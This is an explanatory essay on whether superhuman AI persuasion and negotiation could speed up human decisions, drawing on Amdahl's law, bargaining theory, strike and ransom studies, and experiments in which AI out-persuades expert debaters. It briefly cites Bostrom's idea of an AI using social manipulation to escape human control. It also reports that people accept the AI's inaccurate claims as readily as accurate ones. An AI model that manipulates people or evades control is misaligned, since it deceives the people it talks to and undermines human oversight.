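# Could superhuman persuasion and negotiation make human decisions faster?

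## What decision latency consists of and what a better negotiator could change

Decision latency is the time from the first proposal of, say, a new factory, a merger or a treaty to a binding decision by the people with authority. For approvals, contracts and political coalitions, it runs from weeks to years. Some people expect AI to shorten it a great deal. They think much of the time is spent getting people to agree, and that an AI that argued and bargained better than any human would get agreement sooner. Others doubt that arguing is the main cause of the delay.

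### Four parts, and a factory

For example, a company's operations director proposes in January that it build a factory, and fifty weeks later the company signs a binding contract for a plot of land in a particular county. The durations in the table are invented for use in the later arithmetic.

| Part of the latency | What happens | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the proposal | Staff work out how much land, power and water the factory needs, shortlist counties and write the case for the board | 6 |
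| Gathering evidence | Engineers test the soil, the grid operator studies the connection, lawyers check who owns the land | 16 |
| Bargaining over terms | The company, the landowner and the county settle the price, the tax relief and who pays for the road | 14 |
| Calendar wait | The papers sit until the next council meeting, the next board meeting or a free place in the grid operator's queue | 14 |

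Calendar wait is time spent waiting for a meeting, a place in a queue, or ratification by another body. People tend to forget it afterwards, since nobody was doing anything during it.

These components are hard to separate in real projects. If the landowner goes silent for three weeks, she may be on holiday, which is calendar wait, or stalling for a better price, which is bargaining. The company can't tell which, so any estimate of how much time bargaining takes is uncertain.

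### Persuading, negotiating, and doing either better than a human

Persuasion means changing what another person believes, wants or intends to do by communicating with them. In a negotiation, parties who need each other's consent exchange offers until they agree on terms or give up. The two overlap because negotiators also argue, but a negotiator can change the deal to suit what people already want instead of persuading them to accept it as it is. For example, if a county wants a road and the landowner wants her money before the tax year ends, there may be terms that suit them both.

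Researchers usually measure persuasion by the persuasion effect, the change in agreement, in percentage points, relative to a control conversation. An AI is superhuman at persuasion if it produces a larger effect than the best human specialists can with the same audience and the same time. Negotiation has no single measure. One can look at how often the parties agree, how long they take, how large a surplus they create (their total gain from the agreement) and how they divide it. An AI could be superhuman on one of these measures and not on another. It might win its client a larger share than any human could without saving any time, and a landowner who knew she was facing such an AI would have good reason to hire a lawyer and slow down. For speed, the relevant skill is reaching agreements at least as good for the parties in less time.

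Writers set very different standards for "superhuman" ability. The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* ranks persuaders by level, and its "ordinary human" level is already as good as the best car salesman at the local dealership. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Here, a superhuman negotiator is an AI that persuades and bargains better than the best human specialists, a standard between those two. An AI could comfortably exceed this standard and still fall far short of Bostrom's.

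### Three routes to a faster decision

Such an AI could save time by changing opinions, but only where someone's opinion is causing the delay. For example, if it persuaded a county councillor who opposes the factory to support it, the company would not have to spend weeks answering her objections.

It could also save time by finding terms that everyone accepts. In this case the councillor still dislikes lorries, but the AI works out that she would vote for the factory if the lorries used the northern road, and that the company would gladly pay for this. A human mediator might have found the same deal in the tenth week, after going back and forth between them.

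The third route is to change the procedure. For example, the council could let an official approve standard land sales on any working day, or the grid operator could start its study before the parties settle the price. Opinions of the factory and the terms of the deal stay the same. Of the three routes, only this one acts directly on calendar wait. But changing the council's rules is itself a decision that needs a proposal, will have its own objectors and has to wait for a meeting.

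None of the three does much to shorten the soil tests. An AI might persuade the board to sign without them, which would save weeks but remove a safeguard. Whether the company would be better off depends on the condition of the soil.

### Amdahl's law

How much the whole process gains from speeding up one part of it is a matter of arithmetic. The rule carries the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who stated it in 1967 for machines with many processors. Let a process take total time T, and let f be the share of that time which someone manages to accelerate, s times over. The accelerated share now takes fT/s and the rest still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old time by the new gives the overall speed-up:

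S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows without limit, f/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f). The part a negotiator doesn't speed up therefore limits the overall speedup, however skilled the negotiator is.

Suppose, generously, that the AI takes over both the preparation and the bargaining in the factory case, which together take 20 of the 50 weeks, so f = 0.4. If it does this work ten times faster, the 20 weeks shrink to 2, the project takes 32 weeks, and S is about 1.56. If it does the work instantly, the project takes 30 weeks and S is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Going from ten times faster to instant saves two more weeks, while halving the calendar wait would save seven. To make the whole decision ten times faster, the AI would need to eliminate 45 of the 50 weeks, most of which are spent on engineering work and calendar waits.

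*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) runs the same calculation for chip design. If writing the candidate design takes a fifth of the time and AI makes it 20 times faster, the whole episode speeds up 1.235 times, against a ceiling of 1.25. The one-fifth share is an assumption here too. The paper cautions that real workflows are not purely serial, and that their length depends on the critical path (the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before) and on whether the people needed are available. This caution applies more strongly to committees than to chips. If the 14 weeks of haggling in the factory case ran alongside the 16 weeks of tests, the project would take 36 weeks, and eliminating the haggling would save no time. Using the share of time people spend bargaining in the formula can therefore overstate the gain. The formula also omits the time saved by running steps side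 by side without making any of them faster.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work, with human thought as the part that limits the speedup. In its model, AI agents handle the routine subtasks, but a person has to think through whatever is new, and adding agents does not shorten that thinking. The paper also discusses the standard counterpoint, Gustafson's law, in which extra capacity is used to do more work in the same time. For example, a company with tireless negotiators could bargain with twelve counties at once instead of two and end up with a far better site, but the decision would still take fifty weeks.

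The arithmetic matters beyond any one company because decisions often have to wait for one another. Suppose an AI takes a day to design a power plant that would have taken engineers a year. The plant then needs a site, a permit, a grid connection and a loan, each of which takes six months and can't start until the one before is done. Getting from idea to construction now takes about two years instead of three. If human decisions happen in sequence like this, they limit how quickly fast thinking can lead to factories, power plants and laws.

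### Those who expect a large effect

Social manipulation is one of the six superpowers on Bostrom's list. The guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises his view that an AI might use it to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants. Bostrom was writing about an AI that tries to take over the world, not about the speed of planning permission. His claim applies to planning decisions only if the skill that wins supporters also works on people whose job is to apply rules. The same guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

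Some writers on AI risk forums think that an AI only slightly better than the best human persuader would be enough. It could talk to every member of a group separately and at the same time, fitting its case to each, whereas a politician has to give everyone the same speech. One of these writers imagines a likeable but not especially clever AI that brings together capable people who would otherwise never have cooperated. This argument is more useful than Bostrom's for the question of decision latency because it includes a way to save time. Software can talk to all the parties on the same evening, while a human go-between visits them one after another.

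Other forum writers answer that persuasion has a low ceiling. They argue that past a modest level of skill, salespeople succeed by finding the right customers and making many attempts. This is a weak argument against AI in sales, because software can easily make many attempts. It is a stronger argument against AI in government, where many decisions need the consent of a particular person or body, called a veto player. If a decision needs a county council's approval, an AI can't seek a more receptive council instead.

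The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes the most direct claim about speed. Its essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that an AI company with a superintelligent system could use it to remove whatever still held the company up, for instance by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape", which is the procedure route described above. The essay also calls AI's influence on government regulation a potential feedback loop, but it doesn't describe the steps in either place. Against the claim that AI will spread slowly, it holds that the boldest users set the pace, and it cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Those figures show people adopting a tool without waiting for their institutions, but they don't show whether the institutions then decide any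 faster. The essay's most striking case is the suspicion that a chatbot supplied the formula for the American tariffs of 2025, which the government denies. Even if that is true, the chatbot only saved time in preparation, for a president who could already act without waiting for a vote. The boldest can set the pace where one party can act alone, but a decision that needs the consent of five parties has to wait for the slowest of them.

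### Those who expect the institutions to hold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in a 2025 essay and then in a newsletter of the same name, AI as Normal Technology. They do not expect AI progress to stall, but they argue that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. In their account, habits change slowly but predictably, while solving coordination problems and reforming rigid institutions is much more uncertain. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. They add that the parts of a workflow that AI takes over are seldom the bottleneck, since earlier technology has already sped them up, and that in fields such as legal services the gains feed an arms race between the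 two sides. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan sums up the pace of adoption as "human speed". He notes that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

The external limits Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind are largely other people (officials, professional bodies, voters), so a system that was superhuman at persuasion would act on those limits. Their argument therefore also needs the premise that AI will not become much better than humans at persuasion. They partly supply it by predicting that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there is no particular reason evolution would have brought human abilities to their maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he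 had misread them, since by human ability they mean what people can do with training and tools, which keeps growing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns only persuading people to act against their interests, so experiments in which AI out-persuades human experts do not refute it unless they ask people to do that. The prediction also does not cover the many delayed decisions in which every party would gain from agreeing. The landowner, for example, wants to sell. If she and the company take fourteen weeks to agree on terms, an AI that found the terms in one week would not be persuading anyone against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be entirely right about manipulation, and AI could still make such decisions faster.

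Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is sceptical only about pace in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, running in millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then lists five things that would still slow it down: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical laws. The first includes "anything involving communicating with people". The fourth includes laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, and he gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as examples of technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back.

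Amodei's estimates resemble Amdahl's law. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, but he is very sceptical of fitting 100 years into one, because some experiments must follow others and each has a minimum duration. He is more hopeful about approvals than his list suggests. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because they have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work, and that the process is shorter when a treatment works very well. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two would arguably have been enough. If he is right, a better proposal can shorten the gathering of evidence without any persuasion. He also expects AI to find ways around human constraints in the longer run, such as by helping to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on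 AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a comment on his essay, puts more weight than he does on human imperfections and on current institutional and legal constraints.

Amodei does think that some persuaders have skills that benefit from intelligence, and cites Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He also says that people tend to adopt a technology when the choice is theirs individually, while the technologies truly held back, like nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. This makes it hard to speed up a permit through persuasion, because the slowest decisions are the ones in which winning over any single person settles least. *levels of superpersuasion* gives the example of prison inmates, who do not generally talk their way out. A superhuman persuader might do better than they do, but even a guard who was completely won over would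 have no authority to sign a release.

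## Why bargaining takes time: the theoretical models

In the factory example, the company and the landowner haggle for fourteen weeks, although both want the sale and each week of delay leaves both worse off. They would both have done better to agree in week one to the price they reach in week fourteen. Economists ran into this puzzle when studying strikes. In the 1930s the British economist John Hicks concluded that most strikes came from "faulty negotiation". *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020), a review of the theory, still takes that explanation seriously. If Hicks was right, better negotiators would save nearly all of the fourteen weeks. Most later models predict delay even between competent bargainers, and they differ a good deal on what would shorten it.

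### Two informed parties agree at once

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, set up the game on which most of this work builds. Two players have to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a proposal of his own, with no limit on the number of rounds. Waiting costs them something: each round of delay multiplies the value of the pie by a discount factor δ, a number below 1. (With a discount rate r and a gap of t between offers, δ is e^(−rt).)

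Suppose both players have the same δ. The proposer has to offer the responder just enough that he accepts rather than waiting one round to become the proposer himself. If a proposer's share is x, waiting is worth δx to the responder, so 1 − x = δx and x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer asks for about 53% and the responder accepts immediately, because she has worked out what waiting is worth to him and offered him exactly that. As the time between offers shrinks, the split approaches one half each.

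Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost per round, in which case the player with the lower cost takes the whole pie. In both versions, the split depends on the players' patience. Tracy (1986) concluded in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes* that if both sides know the size of the pie and each other's costs, they have nothing to learn from bargaining and should sign at the outset, a result that made the model very useful to people who study strikes. Rubinstein's game therefore can't explain fourteen weeks of haggling without some addition.

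### Waiting as proof

Economists have most often explained delay by adding private information to their models, something one party knows and the other cannot check. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) surveys these models. A buyer who badly wants the land gains by acting lukewarm. The seller knows this and doesn't believe buyers who seem lukewarm, so a buyer who really is lukewarm has to give something up to convince her.

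Take a buyer who values a good at either 100 or 40, and only he knows which. The good costs the seller nothing. If she knew his value, they would split it evenly, so the price would be 50 or 20. The low-value buyer would like to prove that he is one, and he can do it by waiting. A high-value buyer gains 50 if he pays 50 today. If he passed himself off as a low-value buyer by waiting T months, he would pay only 20 and gain 80, but the delay would reduce the worth of that gain to 80e^(−rT). The wait becomes convincing when copying it no longer pays:

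50 = 80e^(−rT), which gives T = ln(1.6)/r

At a discount rate of 10% a month, T is 4.7 months. So a high-value buyer pays 50 on the first day, while a low-value buyer makes no offer until the fifth month, when he offers 20 and the seller accepts. He and the seller each gain 20, but discounted to the first day each gain is worth only 12.5. The delay that proves his value is low therefore reduces the surplus from 40 to 25.

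*Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) gives the full model of this kind, in which bargainers choose how long to wait before they answer. The delay does not vanish as the minimum time between offers becomes small, because it does not depend on how quickly anyone can draft an offer, as the equation in the example shows. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* extends the idea to cases where both sides have private information. The bargainer who expects to gain more is more impatient and concedes earlier. Every worthwhile trade eventually happens, but after a delay.

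A low-value buyer could have a superhuman persuader tell the seller that he cannot pay more than 40, but a high-value buyer could have it make the same claim just as persuasively. A seller who understands this will ignore them both. If she instead believes every buyer, the deal closes on the first day, but she loses 30 on every high-value buyer and is unlikely to accept that for long.

An audit can convince the seller when the buyer's own claim can't. If an accountant whom the seller trusts inspects the buyer's books and certifies the value of 40, the delay T falls to zero, or to however long the accountant takes. The buyer and the seller would each gain 7.5 from an instant audit, so they could pay up to 15 for one between them. Partial evidence also shortens the wait. With a high value H and a low value L, the wait is ln(2 − L/H)/r, so showing the seller that the buyer's value is at most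 50 cuts it from 4.7 months to 1.8. An AI that could work out the buyer's value from his accounts, his competitors' prices and his past purchases would therefore save more time than one that spoke well on his behalf.

Chun and colleagues consider a union that doesn't know how much a firm can afford. The least profitable firm gains by disclosing its accounts. The union then knows that any firm still keeping quiet is more profitable, so the next least profitable firm discloses as well, and so on until no firm has anything left to hide. They doubt that this goes all the way in practice, because accounts show accounting profit, while the union cares about what the firm could really afford, and management will usually know more about that. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, also state that the theory needs information that the other side cannot easily verify.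 How much delay AI removes therefore depends on how much easier it makes verification.

Changing the terms can also shorten the wait. Suppose the seller thinks there is one chance in four that the buyer has the high value, and expects about 22 from the waiting game. A mediator could propose an immediate sale at 25 whatever the buyer's value. All three would prefer this to waiting, because the seller gets more than 22, the low-value buyer gains 15 instead of 12.5, and the high-value buyer does much better. The seller must, however, be able to resist reopening the price once the buyer says yes. The approach stops working when she puts the chance of a high value above 40%, because she then expects more from waiting than any price the low-value buyer would accept to avoid it.

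In the example, both sides know that a deal is worth making. The problem is worse when they don't, for instance because the landowner may value her land more than the company does. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can then secure every worthwhile deal without loss if taking part is voluntary, nobody puts in outside money and each side can lie about its value. Ausubel and colleagues explain that the result covers bargaining over time as well as single meetings, so the loss can take the form of delay. When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure captures 84% of the potential gains. It does this by forbidding trade whenever the gain is less than 0.25, even if the parties can see that they are giving up a worthwhile deal.

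A superhuman mediator faces the same limit unless it breaks one of the conditions. It could check what people say, or exploit the fact that the two sides' values are related, which the survey notes may make efficient trade possible. It could also bring in more traders. In large markets the loss shrinks with the square of the number on each side, so ten times as many buyers and sellers cut it to about a hundredth. This favours an AI that talks to many landowners at once.

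### When faster offers remove the delay and when they don't

The 4.7-month delay disappears if one rule of the example changes. Suppose that the seller makes all the offers, one a week, that the buyer is equally likely to have either value, and that she cannot commit to keeping her price after a refusal. A high-value buyer knows that she will ask 40 next week, so he won't pay much more than 41 now. She therefore asks a little over 41, and if he refuses, she asks 40, which he will accept whatever his value. They agree within a week. If she makes an offer every day, she opens at about 40.20 and they agree by the second day.

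Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who suggested it in 1972. Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved a general version in 1986. According to Ausubel and colleagues, if a deal is certain to be worth making and the buyers' possible values meet a technical condition, the number of rounds has an upper limit that does not depend on how patient the parties are. For example, if bargaining takes at most eight rounds and an AI can complete a round in a second, the delay is at most eight seconds.

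The seller earns less when she can make offers faster, so she has a reason to forbid her AI to haggle. If she made only one offer a month, she could open at nearly 46, because the high-value buyer would pay more to avoid a longer wait. If she can bind herself, her best policy in this case is to hold the price at 100, which brings in 50 on average, compared with about 40 from haggling. A high-value buyer then buys on the first day, and a low-value buyer never gets the good. Software that could hold to a price more firmly than any salesman would therefore end the delay partly by preventing some sales.

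The same two values lead to a deal in a week or in nearly five months, depending on whether the buyer can make himself unreachable. Critics of the signalling models ask what stops the seller from coming back with a lower price while the buyer is silent. Cramton and Tracy, who also assume that a party can make itself unreachable, acknowledge the criticism. They answer that much the same outcome can arise with frequent offers if a party's willingness to accept can depend on earlier offers. An AI agent that anyone can reach at any hour makes silence harder to keep up, but its owner can switch it off.

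Hart (1989), in *Bargaining and Strikes*, showed that long delays can occur even when offers are fairly frequent and neither side uses strategic silence. His model requires a small gap between offers and a "crunch point" after which the dispute becomes much more expensive, for example because the firm runs out of stock to sell. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, calculated the size of the effect in their own signalling model. If a strike wastes 25% of the firm's output value throughout, it lasts 32 days on average. If the waste jumps to 75% after the first 30 days, the average rises to 61 days. The higher later costs raise the stakes over the wage, so a firm gains more by showing that it is poor, and showing this still costs little in the first month. If the waste instead falls to 5% because the firm has trained replacement workers, the average strike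 lasts a week. A negotiator who truthfully warns that things will soon get much worse may therefore still lengthen the dispute.

### Strikes, holdouts and ransoms as tests

Cramton and Tracy's 1992 paper covers 5,002 American contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each involving at least 1,000 workers. A dispute arose in 57% of them. The union went on strike in 10% and held out in 47%, meaning that its members kept working under the expired contract while talks continued. Among negotiations still unsettled a day after the old contract expired, the median dispute lasted 37 days.

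In their model, the firm knows what a settlement is worth to it and the union doesn't. The firm accepts the union's opening demand if the settlement is worth a lot to it, and otherwise waits to prove that it isn't. If the union's uncertainty runs to 7% either side of the average value, the model yields disputes in 52% of talks, lasting 32 days on average. The match with real disputes is weaker than it looks, because they chose the 7% to fit and compared the model's average with the median of the real disputes, whose mean was 65 days. They do not claim to have tested the theory. The exercise does show that modest uncertainty is enough to produce a month of delay between competent people.

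The model also implies that raising the pressure doesn't shorten a dispute. The firm signals by enduring the dispute, and the union's decision to strike signals nothing. Under the model's assumptions, the firm takes as long to signal in a strike as in a holdout, even if the strike costs a hundred times as much per day. This is because the higher cost increases the firm's loss from waiting and its eventual saving on wages in the same proportion.

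An older objection is that the signalling models fit real strikes only if interest rates are absurdly high. Chun and colleagues credit it to John Kennan and Robert Wilson, whose surveys sorted the field into models of screening, signalling and attrition. The objection applies to the buyer example, which uses a discount rate of 10% a month. At 10% a year, the low-value buyer would have to stay away for four years and eight months. Chun and colleagues think that Cramton and Tracy's version, which includes holdouts, answers much of the objection.

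Tracy's earlier test is more direct. He studied major contract negotiations in American manufacturing from 1973 to 1977, using the volatility of a firm's share price as a proxy for the union's uncertainty about the firm's profits. Strikes were more common where uncertainty was higher, and the link was strongest for the firm-specific part of the volatility, about which managers are likely to know more than anyone else. Investors have every reason to learn what they can from public information, and Tracy measured the uncertainty that remained. An AI reading the same public documents might therefore not reduce it much, but access to the firm's internal figures would.

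Better evidence that waiting works as a signal comes from seventeenth-century Algiers. Spanish missions sailed there to buy back people Barbary pirates had captured and sold into slavery. *Pirates of the Mediterranean* (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018) uses notaries' records of 22 missions between 1575 and 1692, which list 4,680 freed captives. The slave owners did not know how much money a family had sent. The negotiators had instructions to hide their interest in the people they most wanted to free, and to delay.

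In a plain comparison, ransoms fell by only about 1% for each extra year in captivity. But owners who overrated a captive also tended to hold him longer, which masks some of the effect of delay. Ambrus and colleagues therefore looked at unintended delay. Families living far from Madrid, Seville or the ports heard the news later and sent money later, and an owner in Algiers could not easily tell this from tactics. This delay lowered the ransom by about 8% a year, whereas an extra year of age at capture lowered it by about 1%. Hardship in captivity might explain some of the drop, but the researchers estimate that it reduced captives' value to their rescuers by only about 2% a year. The captors seem to have taken delays caused by distance as a sign that the family could pay little.

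In the fitted model, 14% of the total surplus was lost to delay, while the rescuers kept 54% and the owners 32%. Missions sailed roughly three years apart, so turning down an offer could mean three more years of slavery, and for 31% of captives the money had not arrived by the first mission. Much of the captives' wait therefore came from the sailing schedule and from money arriving late, and bargaining determined only which ship they left on. The model suggests that less surplus would have been lost if the owners had sold captives in groups of ten, presumably because the combined value of ten people is easier to guess than the value of one.

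### A reputation for stubbornness

A party may hold out because its opponent thinks it might never give in. In Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's 2000 model, each bargainer has a small chance of being truly stubborn, which means demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. Flexible bargainers imitate the stubborn ones, and the talks become a contest over who gives in first.

Suppose two negotiators each demand 60% of a surplus of 100, so whoever gives in first gets 40. At a discount rate of 10% a month, each loses about 4 for every month of holding out, but gets 20 more if the other gives in first. Holding out is worthwhile if the other gives in at a rate of at least 4/20, or 20% a month. In equilibrium, each concedes at that rate, so one of them gives in after two and a half months on average. If each started with a 5% chance of being stubborn, meaning they would never give in, after fifteen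 months without a concession both can be sure that the other is stubborn.

The delay doesn't depend on how often the two sides make offers, so faster offers save no time. Arguments save little, because a flexible bargainer can claim as well as anyone that he can't concede. Narrowing the gap between the demands saves a lot. If both sides demanded 51%, the average wait would be about six days, so a mediator who talked them down to that would have removed almost all the delay.

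AI agents might also change this game because people can inspect software. If a landowner could show the company that her agent's instructions rule out any price below 60, the company would do best to accept immediately. An owner who declined to show her instructions would reveal that she would accept less. Bargaining this way would be quick, but it would reward whoever bought the most rigid agent first. If both sides had rigid agents, they would reach no agreement.

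### Optimism, and waiting for something to change

In Muhamet Yildiz's 2004 paper "Waiting to Persuade", the parties hold different beliefs about the future, and one delays agreement because it expects events to change the other's mind. Chun and colleagues make the related point that a union and a firm can honestly disagree about who would win a strike, even when they have the same information.

Suppose that a landowner and a buyer are waiting for a valuation report on the land. The landowner will get 70 of the surplus of 100 if the report favours her and 30 if it doesn't, and the buyer will get the rest. Each side is 80% sure that the report will favour it, so each expects 62. If the report is due in a month, the delay reduces the value of that 62 to about 56 today. No division of 100 gives both sides that much, so they wait. If the report is due in three months, the 62 is worth only about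 46 today, so they settle immediately. They switch from waiting to settling when the report is a little over two months away. In this case, an AI that cut the time needed for the valuation from three months to one would delay the agreement by a month.

Good arguments shorten this kind of delay. If an adviser whom both trusted persuaded them that the odds were even, each would expect 50 and have no reason to wait. It would also be enough for one of them to adopt the other's forecast. But an adviser who works for one side can lengthen the delay by making the client even surer of winning. Better terms work even when nobody changes their mind. The two can sign today and let the report set the price, so that she gets either 70 or 30. Each expects 62 from signing today and prefers that to 56 next month. The price only has to depend on an event that neither can tamper with.

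A union's members can be overoptimistic in a similar way. Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson argued in 1969 that strikes happen when members expect a higher wage than the firm will pay. The leaders know better, but they let the strike go ahead to avoid looking like sell-outs, and it lasts until lost pay has lowered the members' expectations. An AI that could talk with every member at once might lower those expectations in an evening instead of weeks, if the members believed it. Like the seller in the first example, they have reason to be wary, since the firm would like them to think it is poor whether or not it is.

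Waiting is sometimes the right choice. In a 1995 model by Antonio Merlo and Charles Wilson, the total value to be divided changes over time, and fully informed parties delay agreement when they expect a later deal to be worth more, even after discounting for the delay. If the factory deal is worth 100 today and 130 in two months, once the grid operator has confirmed a connection, the later deal is worth about 106 in today's terms. Persuading the parties to sign early would cost them about 6. The best a negotiator could do is draft an option that binds the landowner now and lets the company decide later, which would bring forward the signature but not the construction date.

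### Delay between parties who know everything

Fernandez and Glazer (1989), in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, took Rubinstein's game and let the union choose in each period whether to strike or work. Even though both sides are rational and fully informed, the game has equilibria with several periods of strikes before a settlement. The wage ends up high if the firm expects the union to strike whenever the firm refuses a demand, and stays low if it expects the union never to strike. Either belief can sustain itself, and fear of shifting the talks to the equilibrium that is worse for it can keep either side from making a sensible early offer. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, showed that several equilibria can appear more generally when the parties' actions during a disagreement affect their payoffs.

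Here a mediator only has to name a settlement that each side expects the other to accept, which takes neither proof nor patience, and a widely respected AI might be good at that. The models don't show how often real disputes are of this kind, and the evidence on strikes and ransoms points more towards private information. An older theory, which Chun and colleagues also review, suggests that unions and firms avoid disputes by agreeing beforehand on how to handle whatever comes up. Writing such protocols takes time and money, so they cover only the costliest cases. An AI that could draft and negotiate them with less of both could prevent many disputes.

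Chun and colleagues add a cause of delay that seems much harder to remove by persuasion. A strike may change who holds power afterwards, for instance by breaking the union for good. The firm cannot credibly promise to forgo that advantage, so the two sides may fight even though a deal today would be better for both. In their model, a strike becomes more likely the more the two sides care about the future. Better persuasion does not make the firm's promise more binding, though a court or a law might.

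The table sets out how far a superhuman negotiator could shorten each kind of delay.

| Cause of delay | Better arguments | Faster offers | Proof or different terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy negotiation | Large saving | Some saving | Standard terms and protocols prevent some disputes |
| Private information | Almost none, since anyone can make the same claim | Large saving if the seller can't hold to a price and the buyer can't go silent; otherwise none | An audit removes the delay; a single price for all buyers sometimes does |
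| Costs that jump later in the dispute | Warnings about the jump may lengthen it | Little | An audit, as for other private information |
| Reputation for stubbornness | Large saving if they bring the two demands closer together | None | Open instructions settle it quickly, or rule out a deal if both sides are rigid |
| Optimism about coming events | Large saving if both sides trust the adviser | None | A price that depends on the event allows signing today |
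| Surplus that grows with time | None without a loss to the parties | None | An option brings the signature forward |
| Self-sustaining expectations between informed parties | Possibly large, by naming a settlement both expect to hold | None | A protocol agreed before the dispute |
| A dispute that would shift future power | Little | None | A guarantee that a court can enforce |

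## Experiments on how far AI shifts individual opinions and behaviour

When one person's opinion is holding up a decision, the time an AI could save depends on how far it can shift that opinion, whether the person acts on the new opinion, and how long the shift lasts. Researchers have measured all three, though mostly in text chats with members of the public.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. But results varied considerably across the studies, some of which used models as old as GPT-3, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. In experiments with newer models, AI has clearly outperformed much stronger human opponents.

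### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people from an online survey panel rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a partner who argued for it. The partner was a human or one of several leading AI models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

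The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

The AI's persuasion effect was about 14 points. It beat lay people by 8.2 points, elite debaters by 4.6 and canvassers by 5.9. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. Compared only with AI conversations in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points without the coaching and by 4.1 with it. No individual debater or lay person was more persuasive than the AI.

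Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% switched sides, though a switch can be a small move for someone who began near the middle. A 14-point shift might change a person's vote if it takes them from 40 to 54, but probably not if it takes them from 20 to 34.

### Why the AI won

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed in some conversations, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

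The researchers attribute the lead to the number of claims that a reader could in principle check. The unconstrained AI made about 37 of these per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the persuasion effect. After controlling for it, the researchers detected no difference between human and AI persuaders. This evidence is weaker than that on length and speed, because they did not vary the number of claims on its own, and longer messages contain more of everything. However, the number of claims predicted the effect better than word count did.

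An earlier study with many more participants, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 issues, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This result gives little support to some forum writers' expectation that an AI will win over a whole group by tailoring its case to each member.

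The same researchers estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart, so the researchers expect larger gains from that kind of training than from size. The most persuasive combination they could identify would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Those are big effects for one conversation, but 26.5 points would move a firm opponent who started at 10 only to the undecided part of the scale.

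### Claims that nobody checks

Participants accepted inaccurate claims about as readily as accurate ones. In the comparison with experts, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

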